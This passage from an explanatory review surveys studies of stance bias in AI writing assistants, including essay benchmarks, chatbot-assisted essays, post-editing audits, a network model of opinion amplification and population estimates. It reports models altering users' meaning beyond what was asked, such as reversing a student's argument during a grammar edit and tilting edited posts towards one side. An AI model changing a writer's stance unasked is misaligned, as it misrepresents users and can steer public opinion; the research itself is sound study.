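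*MillStone* (2025), another benchmark of model opinions, found less agreement among models. Those that took the full test agreed almost unanimously on only about 24% of issues. However, an issue counted as agreed only if all the models were less than ten percentage points apart, so a single outlier could rule it out. The benchmark also asked models for a view instead of a piece of writing.

### The comparison with voters

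For 20 of the issues, the researchers had answers from American users of iSideWith, a website where people vote on political questions. They scored Democratic voters, Republican voters and each model's texts by subtracting the share opposed from the share in favour, which gives a score from −1 to 1. The models' scores were closer to the Democrats' on 17 of the 20 issues. The average gap was 0.27 for Democrats and 0.77 for Republicans.

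Users seem to notice this lean. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. But the size of the gap could be quite different for American politics as a whole, because the 20 issues are only those that happened to match the website's questions, and the website's users choose to take part.

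On eight issues, the models were more extreme than the voters of either party. Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty (−0.04), for example, while the models scored about −0.5. This comparison may somewhat overstate how extreme the models are, because it compares one writer's output with a population's opinions. A model that leans slightly against the death penalty might write against it every time and score −1, while a population with the same average view would have people on both sides and score close to zero. A score far from zero therefore shows that a model takes the same side consistently, but its texts may not be extreme.

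The effect on public debate may depend mainly on how consistently the same preference appears across essays. If a million people ask for an essay without stating a view, a small preference that appears in most of the essays could tilt the collection as a whole.

### Newer models and the wording of requests

Results from 2024 are weak evidence about current products. The newest test based on the benchmark is *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, September 2026), which adapted it for the Swedish election. The paper combined 107 policy propositions, most from Swedish voter guides, with 77 of the templates. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Grok 4.3 and the version of GPT that OpenAI offered for chat in May 2026.

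These models differed more visibly. GPT wrote mainly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 propositions. Grok did so on only nine and wrote entirely favourable texts on 50. Grok also stood out on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 to 2, it scored 1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five models averaged about zero.

The difference from GPT-4o-mini may not mean that OpenAI's models have become more neutral, because the issues, the language and the templates also changed. The researchers also had not finished checking their classifier against human coders.

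A bigger problem is that the "neutral" requests may not be neutral. The example that Bruinsma and colleagues give asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is plainly a request to argue for it. The results suggest that the models responded to such wording. No model wrote mainly against any of the 107 propositions, although the list included leaving the EU and leaving NATO. The five models other than Grok supported introducing a third legal gender (0.83 on average) and also supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act (0.79), which points the other way, so their essays probably don't reflect a settled view on gender recognition.

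Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, tested the wording problem directly by comparing templated requests with ones that a language model had written freely, using real messages as examples. The requests covered six topics, including immigration and climate change. When the user's stance was neutral, the templates made the tested models seem to lean further towards whichever side the inserted phrase suggested. People also found the templated requests less realistic, ranking them first in 25% of comparisons, against 36% for the freely written requests and 39% for real ones.

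This affects the original benchmark less, because it mostly inserts a noun phrase such as "the legalization of marijuana". Even so, "helping the homeless" and "the reduction of carbon emissions" name actions, and a text about how to carry them out will look like support. This probably explains some of the favourable defaults, but it can't easily explain the differences between models, since they all received the same wording.

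The Swedish study's comparison with political parties is weak for another reason. Each model was between 1.45 and 1.92 points from each party. The parties' positions were all −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a model that was neutral on everything would also be between 1 and 2 points from every party. The Social Democrats were nearest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant.

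### Essays written largely by a chatbot

In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues on whether money leads to happiness, people used GPT-4o-mini themselves. All the participants were native English speakers in the US. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

Heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to be neutral in relative terms. The reported test statistic is consistent with a rise from roughly 40% of essays in the control group to roughly 70% among heavy users. The difference is large, but it compares 27 people who chose to rely on the chatbot with 45 who did not have that choice.

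If only the heavy users' essays changed, the share of neutral essays among all 55 people with access would be about 15 points higher than in the control group. With groups this small, chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in seven. So the study was probably too small to establish the effect by comparing the randomly assigned groups.

Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the essays failed to convey what the users thought. The questionnaires covered attitudes to AI, writing habits and the finished essay, but not whether money leads to happiness. Perhaps the heavy users had no firm view and the neutral essays suited them. "It depends" is a sensible answer to this question, and many people gave it without any help. One person in the control group wrote that money can make some people happy if they spend it on real needs.

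Still, the chatbot could plausibly have encouraged neutrality. When one participant asked how money leads to happiness, the chatbot began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted" and noting that money does not guarantee happiness. The participant had asked for only one side, so this qualification resembles the unrequested caveats in the benchmark.

Abdulhai and colleagues also examined peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference, where reviewers had reasons to be careful. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one human-written review and one that detection software classed as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human-written ones. The difference is 0.3 points, though the paper's abstract describes it as a full point. The AI-generated reviews also commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility.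 Reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews may be more lenient anyway, so the model isn't necessarily responsible for the higher scores.

### Revising essays from before ChatGPT

People who ask a chatbot for a whole essay may not care much what it argues. To study more careful use, the researchers took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after getting comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with and without the same comments, and compared the results with the students' revisions.

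The models made larger changes than the students did, and the changes were more alike. When asked for a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40–60% and used many more adjectives. Positive and negative words both became more common. The students hardly changed any of these.

In some essays, the argument changed too. One student presented both sides, said that both had valid points, and concluded in favour of the cars. GPT-5-mini's version dropped the remark about valid points and called continued deployment "the responsible course". Another student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to revise the grammar, reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, without the "perhaps".

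People who ask for a grammar check don't want their meaning changed. But Abdulhai and colleagues do not report how many of the 86 essays changed in this way, so these examples cannot show how common the problem is. The evidence that meaning changed across the essays as a whole comes from embeddings.

### What embeddings can mistake for a change of opinion

An embedding is a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, where essays with similar content should lie close together. The researchers embedded each essay before and after revision, then plotted the points in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. An arrow from the first draft to the revision shows how far and in which direction the essay moved. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' were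 mostly longer and pointed the same way.

The lengths of the arrows depend heavily on the request. On the map made with one embedding model, grammar edits by GPT-5-mini and Gemini moved the essays by about 0.04 to 0.05. The edits that the paper calls "minimal" moved them by 0.24 to 0.35. But the prompt for those edits told the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, which most people would consider a major edit, so the larger shifts aren't evidence that models ignore requests to change little.

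Grammar edits also changed the essays more when the model received the expert comments. On a map made with another embedding model, GPT-5-mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.013 without the comments and by 0.042 with them. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. Some of the changes in content may have been attempts to follow the expert's advice.

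Even a long arrow doesn't necessarily mean that the opinion changed, because an embedding also reflects a text's topic, vocabulary and formality. If a chatbot removed "I" and "my street" from Hanna's post about the market square and added words like "accessibility", the post could move a long way on the map while her support for the plan stayed at 60. Tone can also mislead. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) point out in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* that people can express the same stance in positive or negative language.

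An embedding can also miss a change in stance. "The square should be closed to cars" and "the square should not be closed to cars" have the same topic and nearly the same words, so a general-purpose embedding may place them close together. Claude Haiku's reversal of the student's reason might therefore have produced little movement on the map. For stance detection, researchers sometimes train models to separate opposing positions, as in *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026).

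The arrows show that the three models pushed different writers towards a similar kind of text, and the result held with more than one embedding model. Testing whether the models also pushed the writers towards a similar opinion would require readers to rate the stance of each essay before and after revision, without knowing which version is which.

### Why some texts become neutral and others more extreme

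Heavy chatbot users produced more neutral essays, whereas readers in the UK experiment by Röttger and colleagues judged people who wrote with AI to be more extreme. The tasks behind these results had little in common:

| What the writer supplied | What the model wrote | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An issue, with no stance | The whole text | Stance of the text, judged by a model | Neutral on some issues, one-sided on others |
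| A question about money and happiness, sometimes with ideas or a draft | Usually at least 40% of the essay | For, against or neutral, judged by a model | More neutral |
| A complete essay on self-driving cars | A revised essay | Distance between embeddings, plus examples | More alike; some examples more favourable to the cars |
| A rating, reasons or a full paragraph | A paragraph of similar length | Readers' impressions of the writer | More extreme |

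The benchmark tested the same models and templates with and without a stance, and its results support the idea that the direction depends on whether the model knows which side the writer is on. When requests were neutral, each model wrote mainly neutral texts on between 55 and 78 issues. When requests named a side, every model did so on six or fewer.

Naming a side or listing reasons doesn't show how strongly the writer holds the view, so mild and firm supporters will probably get the same overwhelmingly favourable text. But missing information can't explain all of the exaggeration, because the models that Liu and colleagues tested also overstated moderate positions they had been given explicitly.

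The topics probably contributed as well. Whether money leads to happiness invites a qualified answer, while the UK propositions asked people to support or oppose a policy. The measures also differ. In Abdulhai's study, an essay that goes from lukewarm to passionate support counts as "for" both times, so the essays that took a side could have become more extreme without changing category. No study has yet scored the same texts with both measures.

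How much of their own text writers supply seems to affect the size of the shift more than its direction. The student essays shifted most when models completed or expanded them, and least when models corrected their grammar. Similarly, supplying a full draft roughly halved the distortion in the UK study. But *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that even when models improved posts people had already written, the stance shifted consistently in favour of the subject on every topic except atheism.

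## Small edits and collective opinion on a social network

When an assistant changes the stance of a post, the change can spread, because readers may adjust their views and then write posts themselves. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Stratis Tsirtsis and four colleagues measured how language models change the stance of posts they edit, then used a mathematical model to work out how such changes could affect the average opinion on a social network.

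### Scoring posts before and after editing

The researchers gave nine language models short human-written texts on 13 contested topics. Some were Twitter posts on subjects such as abortion, atheism and feminism, which the models had to improve. Others were single sentences from the web on subjects such as gun control and nuclear energy, which the models had to turn into posts. Both collections included a stance label for each text.

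The requests for improvement were "Improve the following post" and two variants, one for a more engaging version and one for a more polished version. A standing instruction told the models to keep the user's voice and meaning. No prompt told the models to favor a side, although asking for a more engaging post invites stronger language. Each model answered every request five times.

The researchers used embeddings to score each text's opinion from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of the human-written texts in favour and, separately, those of the texts against, to get two reference points. A text scores close to 1 if its embedding is much nearer to the first point, and close to 0 if it is much nearer to the second. The final score combines results from five embedding models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. This method put about 87% of the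 Twitter posts and 90% of the web sentences on the correct side of 0.5.

The directional bias is the score after editing minus the score before, averaged over many posts. The researchers sampled up to 200 posts on each side of a topic and kept only those their classifiers placed on the correct side. Their main analysis also left out edited posts that switched sides, since few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view.

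### Which way the edits leaned

Google's Gemma 3 12B made Twitter posts more favourable to their subject on every topic except atheism. Small models from Meta and Mistral behaved similarly, while Alibaba's Qwen3-8B showed a clear bias only on feminism. In their own summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) report that the models also tended to favour gun control and marijuana legalisation and to oppose the death penalty.

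The posts that switched sides mostly show the same leanings. The table gives the share of posts that switched with two of the nine models: Ministral 3 8B, a small model from Mistral, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the most recent model in the audit.

| Topic | Ministral: for to against | Ministral: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 1% | 59% | 1% | 19% |
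| Gun control | 3% | 32% | 1% | 21% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 2% | 33% | 1% | 15% |
| Hillary Clinton | 4% | 16% | 1% | 2% |
| Donald Trump | 9% | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| Atheism | 19% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Death penalty | 23% | 2% | 11% | 2% |

The newer model reversed far fewer posts, but its reversals on feminism, gun control, marijuana and the death penalty still went mainly in one direction. Its few reversals on atheism leaned slightly the other way.

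Some reversals look like misreadings of the post. One Twitter user pretended to be alarmed about cracking ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral treated the alarm as sincere and replaced the hashtag with one supporting climate action. A writer would probably catch that, but a smaller change in the same direction is easier to miss, so the main analysis is more relevant to what people actually publish.

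Tsirtsis and colleagues also asked each model to write a statement about each topic and scored it the same way. The opinions in these statements had a moderate positive correlation with the models' editing biases. On atheism, however, the models wrote favourable statements but tended to shift posts against it when editing. An audit of what a model writes from scratch, such as *IssueBench*, is therefore a poor substitute for testing how it edits.

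A general preference for upbeat language could explain the exception. In the UK study by Röttger and colleagues, readers saw more hope and optimism in AI-assisted paragraphs. In the audit's example Twitter posts, those against atheism express Christian faith, while those in favour of it mock or dispute religion. Making a mocking post uplifting can easily make it religious. For example, Gemma rewrote a joke that Jesus "wasn't real" as a post about how his story still inspires people.

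The same preference would explain why Gemma moved posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. A partisan lean would not explain this. But the preference doesn't obviously explain the results on gun control, where both sides can make a positive case about safety or freedom, so the bias may well have more than one cause.

### Plainer wording or stronger opinion

The score measures how clearly a text belongs to one side, which is not quite the same as how strongly the writer feels. One user asked Clinton and an ally to stop sending emails, but added a hashtag saying they would still vote for her. The post scored 0.72. In the edited version, which scored 0.98, the user "can't wait" to vote for her but needs a break from the emails. The new version is a little more enthusiastic, but the writer supports Clinton in both. Similarly, the atheism score of a post quoting three of the Ten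 Commandments fell from 0.24 to 0.07 when Ministral rewrote it as a chattier reminder to obey them.

If editing only made posts clearer, favourable posts would score higher and hostile ones lower. These changes would cancel out in the average only if both sides were equally unclear to begin with. Suppose there are equal numbers of favourable posts, averaging 0.70, and hostile posts, averaging 0.10, and clearer wording moves these averages to 0.95 and 0.05. The first group gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.05, so the audit would find a bias of 0.10 in favour even though nobody's opinion had changed.

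The researchers checked their measure by telling Gemma to hold political views, in seven steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. As expected, more liberal instructions raised the measured bias for Clinton and lowered it for Trump, while more conservative ones weakened and even reversed the bias in favour of abortion. The scores therefore respond to real changes in slant, but they could still be consistently too high. The check doesn't show how much of the bias under neutral instructions comes from plainer wording.

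Another check used reference points from the Twitter posts to classify the web sentences about abortion, and vice versa. Accuracy remained similar, so the method can work across formats. But people had written both sets of texts, so the check did not test whether polished AI prose resembles the favourable texts for reasons unrelated to its argument. The classifiers also have no category for neutral text. When the researchers audited how Grok, X's AI model, explained posts on the platform, they switched to a different method because so many of Grok's claims were neutral.

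Clearer wording alone can't easily explain the one-sided reversals, since it should push a post away from the middle of the scale rather than across it. The directions of the biases on feminism, gun control and the death penalty are therefore more convincing than their exact sizes. Having people label a few hundred edited posts, without knowing which were edited, would resolve much of this uncertainty. Tsirtsis and colleagues also recommend involving human participants.

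### A model of opinions passing through AI

In a simple model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, people repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of their neighbours' opinions. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen later added stubbornness: people also stay partly attached to the opinion they started with. Tsirtsis and colleagues put an AI system between what people think and what their neighbours read. Person i updates their opinion at each step as follows:

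x_i(t+1) = λ_i x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j W_ij f(x_j(t))

- x_i(t) is person i's opinion at step t, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and x_i(0) is their starting opinion.
- λ_i is person i's stubbornness, the weight they put on their starting opinion. It lies between 0 and 1.
- W_ij is the share of social influence on person i that comes from person j. For each person, the shares add up to 1.
- Σ_j means that the terms for all the people j are added together.
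- f is the AI transformation, which turns the opinion j holds into the opinion others see in j's post.

If f leaves every opinion unchanged, this is the original Friedkin–Johnsen model. For their mathematical results, the researchers used a linear transformation:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here m, also between 0 and 1, is the weight that the writer's own opinion keeps after editing. The neutral point ν is the opinion that editing leaves unchanged. With m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7, an opinion of 0.2 appears as 0.30, and Hanna's opinion of 0.6 appears as 0.62. Editing has the same effect as giving everyone an extra neighbour whose opinion is always 0.7. The researchers call this an "invisible neighbor".

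The linear formula keeps the mathematics manageable, but it can only pull everyone's opinions towards the same point, ν. A strong supporter at 0.9 would therefore come across as slightly milder, at 0.86, whereas readers in the UK study judged people who wrote with AI to be more extreme.

### How repetition amplifies a bias

Two further assumptions make the average easy to calculate. Everyone has the same stubbornness λ, and each person's influence on others also adds up to 1, as it does when each pair of friends influence each other equally. Nobody then counts for more than anyone else, so the average opinion that people read is the average edited opinion. If a(t) is the average opinion at step t, then

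a(t+1) = λ a(0) + (1 − λ)[m a(t) + (1 − m)ν]

Eventually the average stops changing. Setting a(t+1) and a(t) to the same value a* and solving gives

a* − a(0) = [(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))] × (1 − m)(ν − a(0))

Without AI, the average opinion would stay at a(0), so the left side is the whole effect of the editing. On the right, (1 − m)(ν − a(0)) is the one-off bias, which is how much the average would change if the AI edited everyone's starting opinion once and nobody reacted. The fraction in square brackets is the amplification factor.

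Suppose people on Hanna's forum start slightly against the plan for the square, with an average opinion of 0.45. Let λ = 0.3, m = 0.8 and ν = 0.7. The one-off bias is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The amplification factor is 0.7/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.7/0.44, or about 1.6. The lasting shift is therefore about 0.08, which moves the average to 0.53, slightly in favour of the plan.

After the first step, the average opinion is 0.485, which is less than the one-off bias would suggest because people partly stick to their starting opinion. But their next posts start from that higher average and the assistant raises them again, so the average reaches 0.505 after the second step and 0.516 after the third. Each increase is smaller than the last, and the average settles at 0.53.

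A high amplification factor doesn't necessarily mean a large shift. All the rows below use the same starting average and neutral point as the example.

| Stubbornness λ | Weight of own opinion m | One-off bias | Amplification factor | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.0025 | 8.3 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.6 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 1.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

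The network amplifies the bias only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. Since m is below 1, this can't happen if people give at least half the weight to their starting opinion. As the edits become very slight, the amplification factor approaches its upper limit of (1 − λ)/λ, which is 9 for λ = 0.1 and about 2.3 for λ = 0.3.

The formula doesn't depend on who is connected to whom, so under these assumptions the same bias would produce the same average shift in a close-knit network as in one split into two hostile camps. Repeated reading and posting cause the amplification. The pattern of connections matters only when some people have more influence than others.

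The shift lasts only while the editing continues. If everyone on the forum stopped using the assistant, the gap between 0.53 and 0.45 would shrink by 30% at each step, because in this model people never forget their starting opinion. Real people may forget it, or come to regard the new opinion as their own. If nothing pulled people back towards their starting opinions, the average would drift to the assistant's neutral point of 0.7.

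### Simulations and the ratio of 8.9

Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated opinions on real networks from Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus to test whether a bias also grows in a more realistic setting. The Twitter network had about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They replaced the linear formula with curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits on each topic. The starting opinions were still invented, with one group of users around 0.75 and another around 0.25. Users also varied a little in stubbornness.

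In the main simulation, 40% of users leaned in favour of abortion, so average opinion started at about 0.45. Average stubbornness was 0.3. Without AI, average opinion stayed against abortion, but it became more favourable as more users had the AI edit their posts. Across topics, a larger editing bias generally went with a larger opinion shift in the same direction. Some individuals on the Twitter and Google Plus networks kept changing their opinions, but average opinions settled.

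The shift was greatest when users were not very stubborn, opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority. When 60% of users edited their posts, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias. The linear formula gives a ratio that high only if people give their starting opinion no more than about a tenth of the weight. If stubbornness was higher, the unequal influence of popular accounts or the shape of Gemma's editing curve must have contributed.

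The ratio of the long-run shift to the one-off bias may also be large partly because the one-off bias is small. Suppose an assistant moves supporters from 0.75 to 0.85 and opponents from 0.25 to 0.20. If 40% of people are supporters, the one-off bias is 0.4 × 0.10 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.01, because the upward and downward edits mostly cancel out. A long-run shift of 0.09 would then be about nine times the one-off bias. With a one-off bias of 0.05, the same ratio would require a shift of 0.45, nearly half the scale. The size of the shift is therefore more informative than the ratio.

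The simulations also rely on uncertain scores. If some of Gemma's measured bias reflects clearer wording, the simulated users react to a change of opinion that human readers might not perceive. And a simulation step could stand for a day or a year, so even if the final average were accurate, we wouldn't know when a population would reach it.

### Who edits, and who discounts the result

In the main simulations, AI users have the assistant edit every post and publish the result unchanged. Writers in the UK study preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, which suggests that even willing users would often keep their own text. If the assistant in the forum example edited a random 60% of posts instead of all of them, the lasting shift would fall from 0.08 to about 0.055.

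People with firm opinions may also be less willing to let an AI rewrite what they say. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested a variant in which users become less likely to use AI as their opinion moves away from the middle. Users could also become less stubborn as the posts they read diverged from their starting opinion. The average moved further in the AI's direction when people with firm opinions used it less, and less far when disagreement made people less stubborn. Both results are the opposite of what the linear formula would imply. The first may occur because Gemma strengthens the views of firm opponents as well as firm supporters, so the average can move further when opponents write for themselves.

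The audit imitated a kind of feature that LinkedIn offered. In July 2026, however, the company announced that it was replacing its "enhance your post" tool with one that proofreads posts without changing the user's voice, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*. That could reduce the bias from built-in editing, though users can still paste a draft into a chatbot. Pangram, which makes AI detection software, flagged 40% of long posts on LinkedIn as entirely AI-generated.

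The network model also assumes that readers give AI-edited posts the same weight as other posts. LinkedIn users clicked the new "seems like AI slop" button more than a million times in two weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button*). The company also said that views of posts it classed as slop had fallen by 40% from a few weeks earlier. Fewer views reduce a post's influence even if its readers give it full weight. But the button catches posts that sound artificial, and a lightly edited post with a slight slant may not sound artificial.

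People may find AI text convincing even if they recognise it. As an earlier section described, labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not detectably reduce their persuasive effect. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) found that participants in group discussions led by AI facilitators trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators steered the outcome.

Readers would also have to discount edited posts heavily to make much difference in the model. Suppose again that the assistant edits 60% of posts on Hanna's forum, and that readers give those posts half the weight of the others. The edited posts still account for 43% of social influence, and the lasting shift falls only from about 0.055 to 0.042.

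### When people can choose their company

The simulated networks never change, whereas real people unfollow accounts that annoy them and join groups they like. Other simulations, such as one by Gu, Luo and colleagues, let opinions and social ties change together. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) describes how people can also influence strangers outside their network through AI platforms, which make predictions from the data that users share.

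In one experiment, AI suggestions affected whom people chose to talk to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026), 711 Americans discussed controversial topics in small online groups. After each of four three-minute rounds, they could stay in their group, move to another or start a new one. Some sessions had no AI assistance, and in others GPT-4o suggested messages that participants could send, edit or ignore.

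The researchers compared two kinds of assistant. The "individual" assistant received only the participant's stance, with instructions to reinforce it even if that was divisive. The "relational" assistant also received the other group members' stances, with instructions to acknowledge their points and look for common ground while staying consistent with the participant's view. The instructions therefore gave each assistant a style of argument, but did not favour either side of the issue.

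Huq and colleagues measured segregation by the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. A value of 1 would mean that people talked only to others with the same opinion, and 0 would mean that opinion made no difference to who talked to whom. With the relational assistant, the correlation fell by 0.135 on average over the four rounds, while without AI it stayed level or rose slightly. The individual assistant had no detectable effect on it, though the groups' average opinions moved further apart than they did without AI.

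Participants with the relational assistant wrote more positive messages, even when they ignored its suggestions. Groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more mixed afterwards, which may explain the result, although the researchers did not randomly assign the tone of a conversation. A constant on-screen reminder to be cooperative had no detectable effect on segregation. The researchers tested the reminder in a separate experiment months later, so that comparison is weaker than the one between the two assistants.

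These findings don't contradict the network model, because they concern who talks to whom and not the average opinion. An assistant could bring opponents together and still tilt everything they write towards one side. In the linear version of the model, if everyone has equal influence, mixing the groups would change which people moved and how far, but not the average shift.

The experiment also provides some evidence about stubbornness (λ), which the amplification depends on most. Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated stance during the session. Twelve minutes of discussion is too short to show how people respond to months of reading posts, but if they are nearly as stubborn about contested issues over that time, λ is probably above 0.5. In the linear model, social influence would then shrink the assistant's bias instead of amplifying it.

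## Measuring influence across a population

To show that writing assistants have moved public opinion, researchers would have to measure people's attitudes and estimate what those attitudes would have been without the assistants. So far, most large-scale evidence is about text rather than attitudes.

### AI writing on the web

About 10% of English-language webpages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing in July 2026, according to *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. The Pew Research Center researchers sampled 10,000 pages from each of 49 snapshots of the web going back to January 2021 and ran the text through Open Pangram, a model that detects AI writing.

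The 35% figure is less certain because only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and the Pew Research Center explains in its methodology that those pages aren't a random subset. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages published before ChatGPT's release, most of them presumably by mistake.

As a check, the Center ran 62,370 pages through a commercial version of the detector. The two versions agreed on 96% of pages, but high agreement is expected when most pages are human-written. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.61. If both flagged similar numbers of pages, each flagged only a little over 60% of the pages the other did. That is good enough to establish a trend, but not to decide who wrote a particular page. The snapshots also contain few pages behind a login and no emails, so they miss much of the writing in which people give their opinions.

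In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, since published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) studied how varied writing is, using more than 880,000 texts across three studies. They scored the complexity of Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts, and measured how much the scores varied each month. After ChatGPT's release, the variation fell in all three collections. However, it had already been falling for the abstracts, and the amount of AI text did not significantly predict the decline for the news articles.

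A controlled test strengthens the evidence for a link to AI. When three models rewrote 2,000 texts from before ChatGPT, the variance in complexity usually fell, by 21% to 50% according to the researchers. They conclude that the rewrites kept the core content, because 87% of the similarity scores between the embeddings of originals and rewrites were above 0.95.

This is good evidence that the rewrites stayed on the same subject but weaker evidence that they kept the same stance, because embeddings can miss a reversal like the one Abdulhai and colleagues found in a student's essay.

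### Why new wording isn't a new opinion

Sourati and colleagues also showed that a change in style can be mistaken for a change in politics. They trained classifiers to predict an author's party from the original text, then applied them to AI-rewritten versions. The classifiers' score fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The errors were skewed in one direction, with Republicans more often misclassified as Democrats after the rewriting.

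A researcher who tracked public opinion with such a classifier would measure a national shift to the left as more people had AI polish their posts, even if nobody changed their mind. The rewriting may also have softened some arguments, but the test didn't examine this separately.

In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), Morteza Dehghani, one of Sourati's co-authors, says that even people who don't use AI start writing more like language models because they want the same polish. But adopting a word like "delve" from a colleague doesn't necessarily change someone's opinions on issues such as immigration.

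The same problem affects the study that comes closest to a population estimate. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after ChatGPT's release. They scored each comment's slant by comparing its words and phrases with those politicians used in Congress in 2021. Commenters who had leaned liberal became more liberal, and those who had leaned conservative became more conservative. The average change was enough to move a median commenter into the most extreme 30% of their side.

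Some details support a role for AI. The polarisation was concentrated among less active users, whose comments also showed the clearest signs of AI assistance. Comments that were probably AI-assisted tended to echo the post they replied to. And if the researchers labelled users by their earlier comments, chance alone would tend to bring later scores back towards the middle, so noise is a less likely explanation for a move outwards.

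But the slant score depends on wording, which AI changes. AI-assisted comments were longer, and a short comment may score near the middle just because it contains few of the phrases on the list. The size of the change is also hard to explain through assisted writing alone. If AI helped with one comment in twenty, those comments would have to shift, on average, twenty times as far as the average across all comments.

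Everyone on the forum gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there was no comparable group without it. Because this happened three weeks after the US midterm elections, Wang and colleagues ran several tests of whether the elections or wider trends explained the results, and they consider both explanations unlikely. The study also measured only the opinions people expressed, not their attitudes.

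### The parts of an estimate

A rough estimate of the effect on attitudes can start from the individual user. For a single issue over one year:

population shift = e × n × r × (δ + k × b)

- e is the share of people who write with an assistant.
- n is the number of assisted texts that each of them writes about the issue in the year.
- δ is the average shift in the writer's attitude per text, in standard deviations. Shifts towards one side count as positive and shifts towards the other as negative.
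- k is the number of readers per text, and b is the average shift per reader, measured in the same way as δ.
- r is the share of these shifts that remains when someone surveys the population.

The best evidence concerns e. In YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, 17% of Americans used AI to write at least weekly, up from 12% the previous August, while 51% never did. Chatbot use in general is much more common. Rainie and Anderson (2026) report in *Human Purpose in Peril* that in May 2026, 65% of US adults had used a language model in the past week. Using this figure for writing would make the estimate almost four times as high.

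The main evidence for n comes from chat logs. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations from three public collections. Its definition of political content was broad enough to include help with a benefits form. Users asked for information, drafts and document processing far more often than they stated an opinion. Zu warns that the collections don't represent AI users in general. In one, people had agreed to make their chats public in return for access to ChatGPT, and in another they had chosen to share the conversation.

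The autocomplete experiments provide values for δ, but only for assistants deliberately given a slant. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people instead discussed policy with a language model in 4,088 conversations, and about 44% said this had changed their views. Across 65 policy questions, the changes correlated with those in earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss the issues with one another. So some of the influence may come from information that people would also have found convincing elsewhere.

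Only a tendency of AI-assisted texts to favour one side contributes to b, the effect on readers. In the UK study by Röttger and colleagues, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers further towards the writer's side, but if equal numbers of writers argue for and against, those extra shifts largely cancel out in the average.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a country is debating whether to close town centres to cars, and that each weekly user of AI writing tools produces 200 assisted texts a year. If one in a hundred of those texts argues about a contested question, and a tenth of those are about cars, then each user writes an average of n = 0.2 such texts a year.

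| Part | Invented or borrowed value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People who write with AI (e) | 17% | National survey |
| Texts on the issue per user (n) | 0.2 a year | Mostly assumed; chat logs from unrepresentative users |
| Shift per text (δ) | 0.05 | A quarter of the 2023 result, to allow for a weaker slant |
| Readers per text (k) | 50 | Assumed |
| Shift per reader (b) | 0.005 | Assumed |
| Share that remains (r) | 25% | A few short follow-ups |

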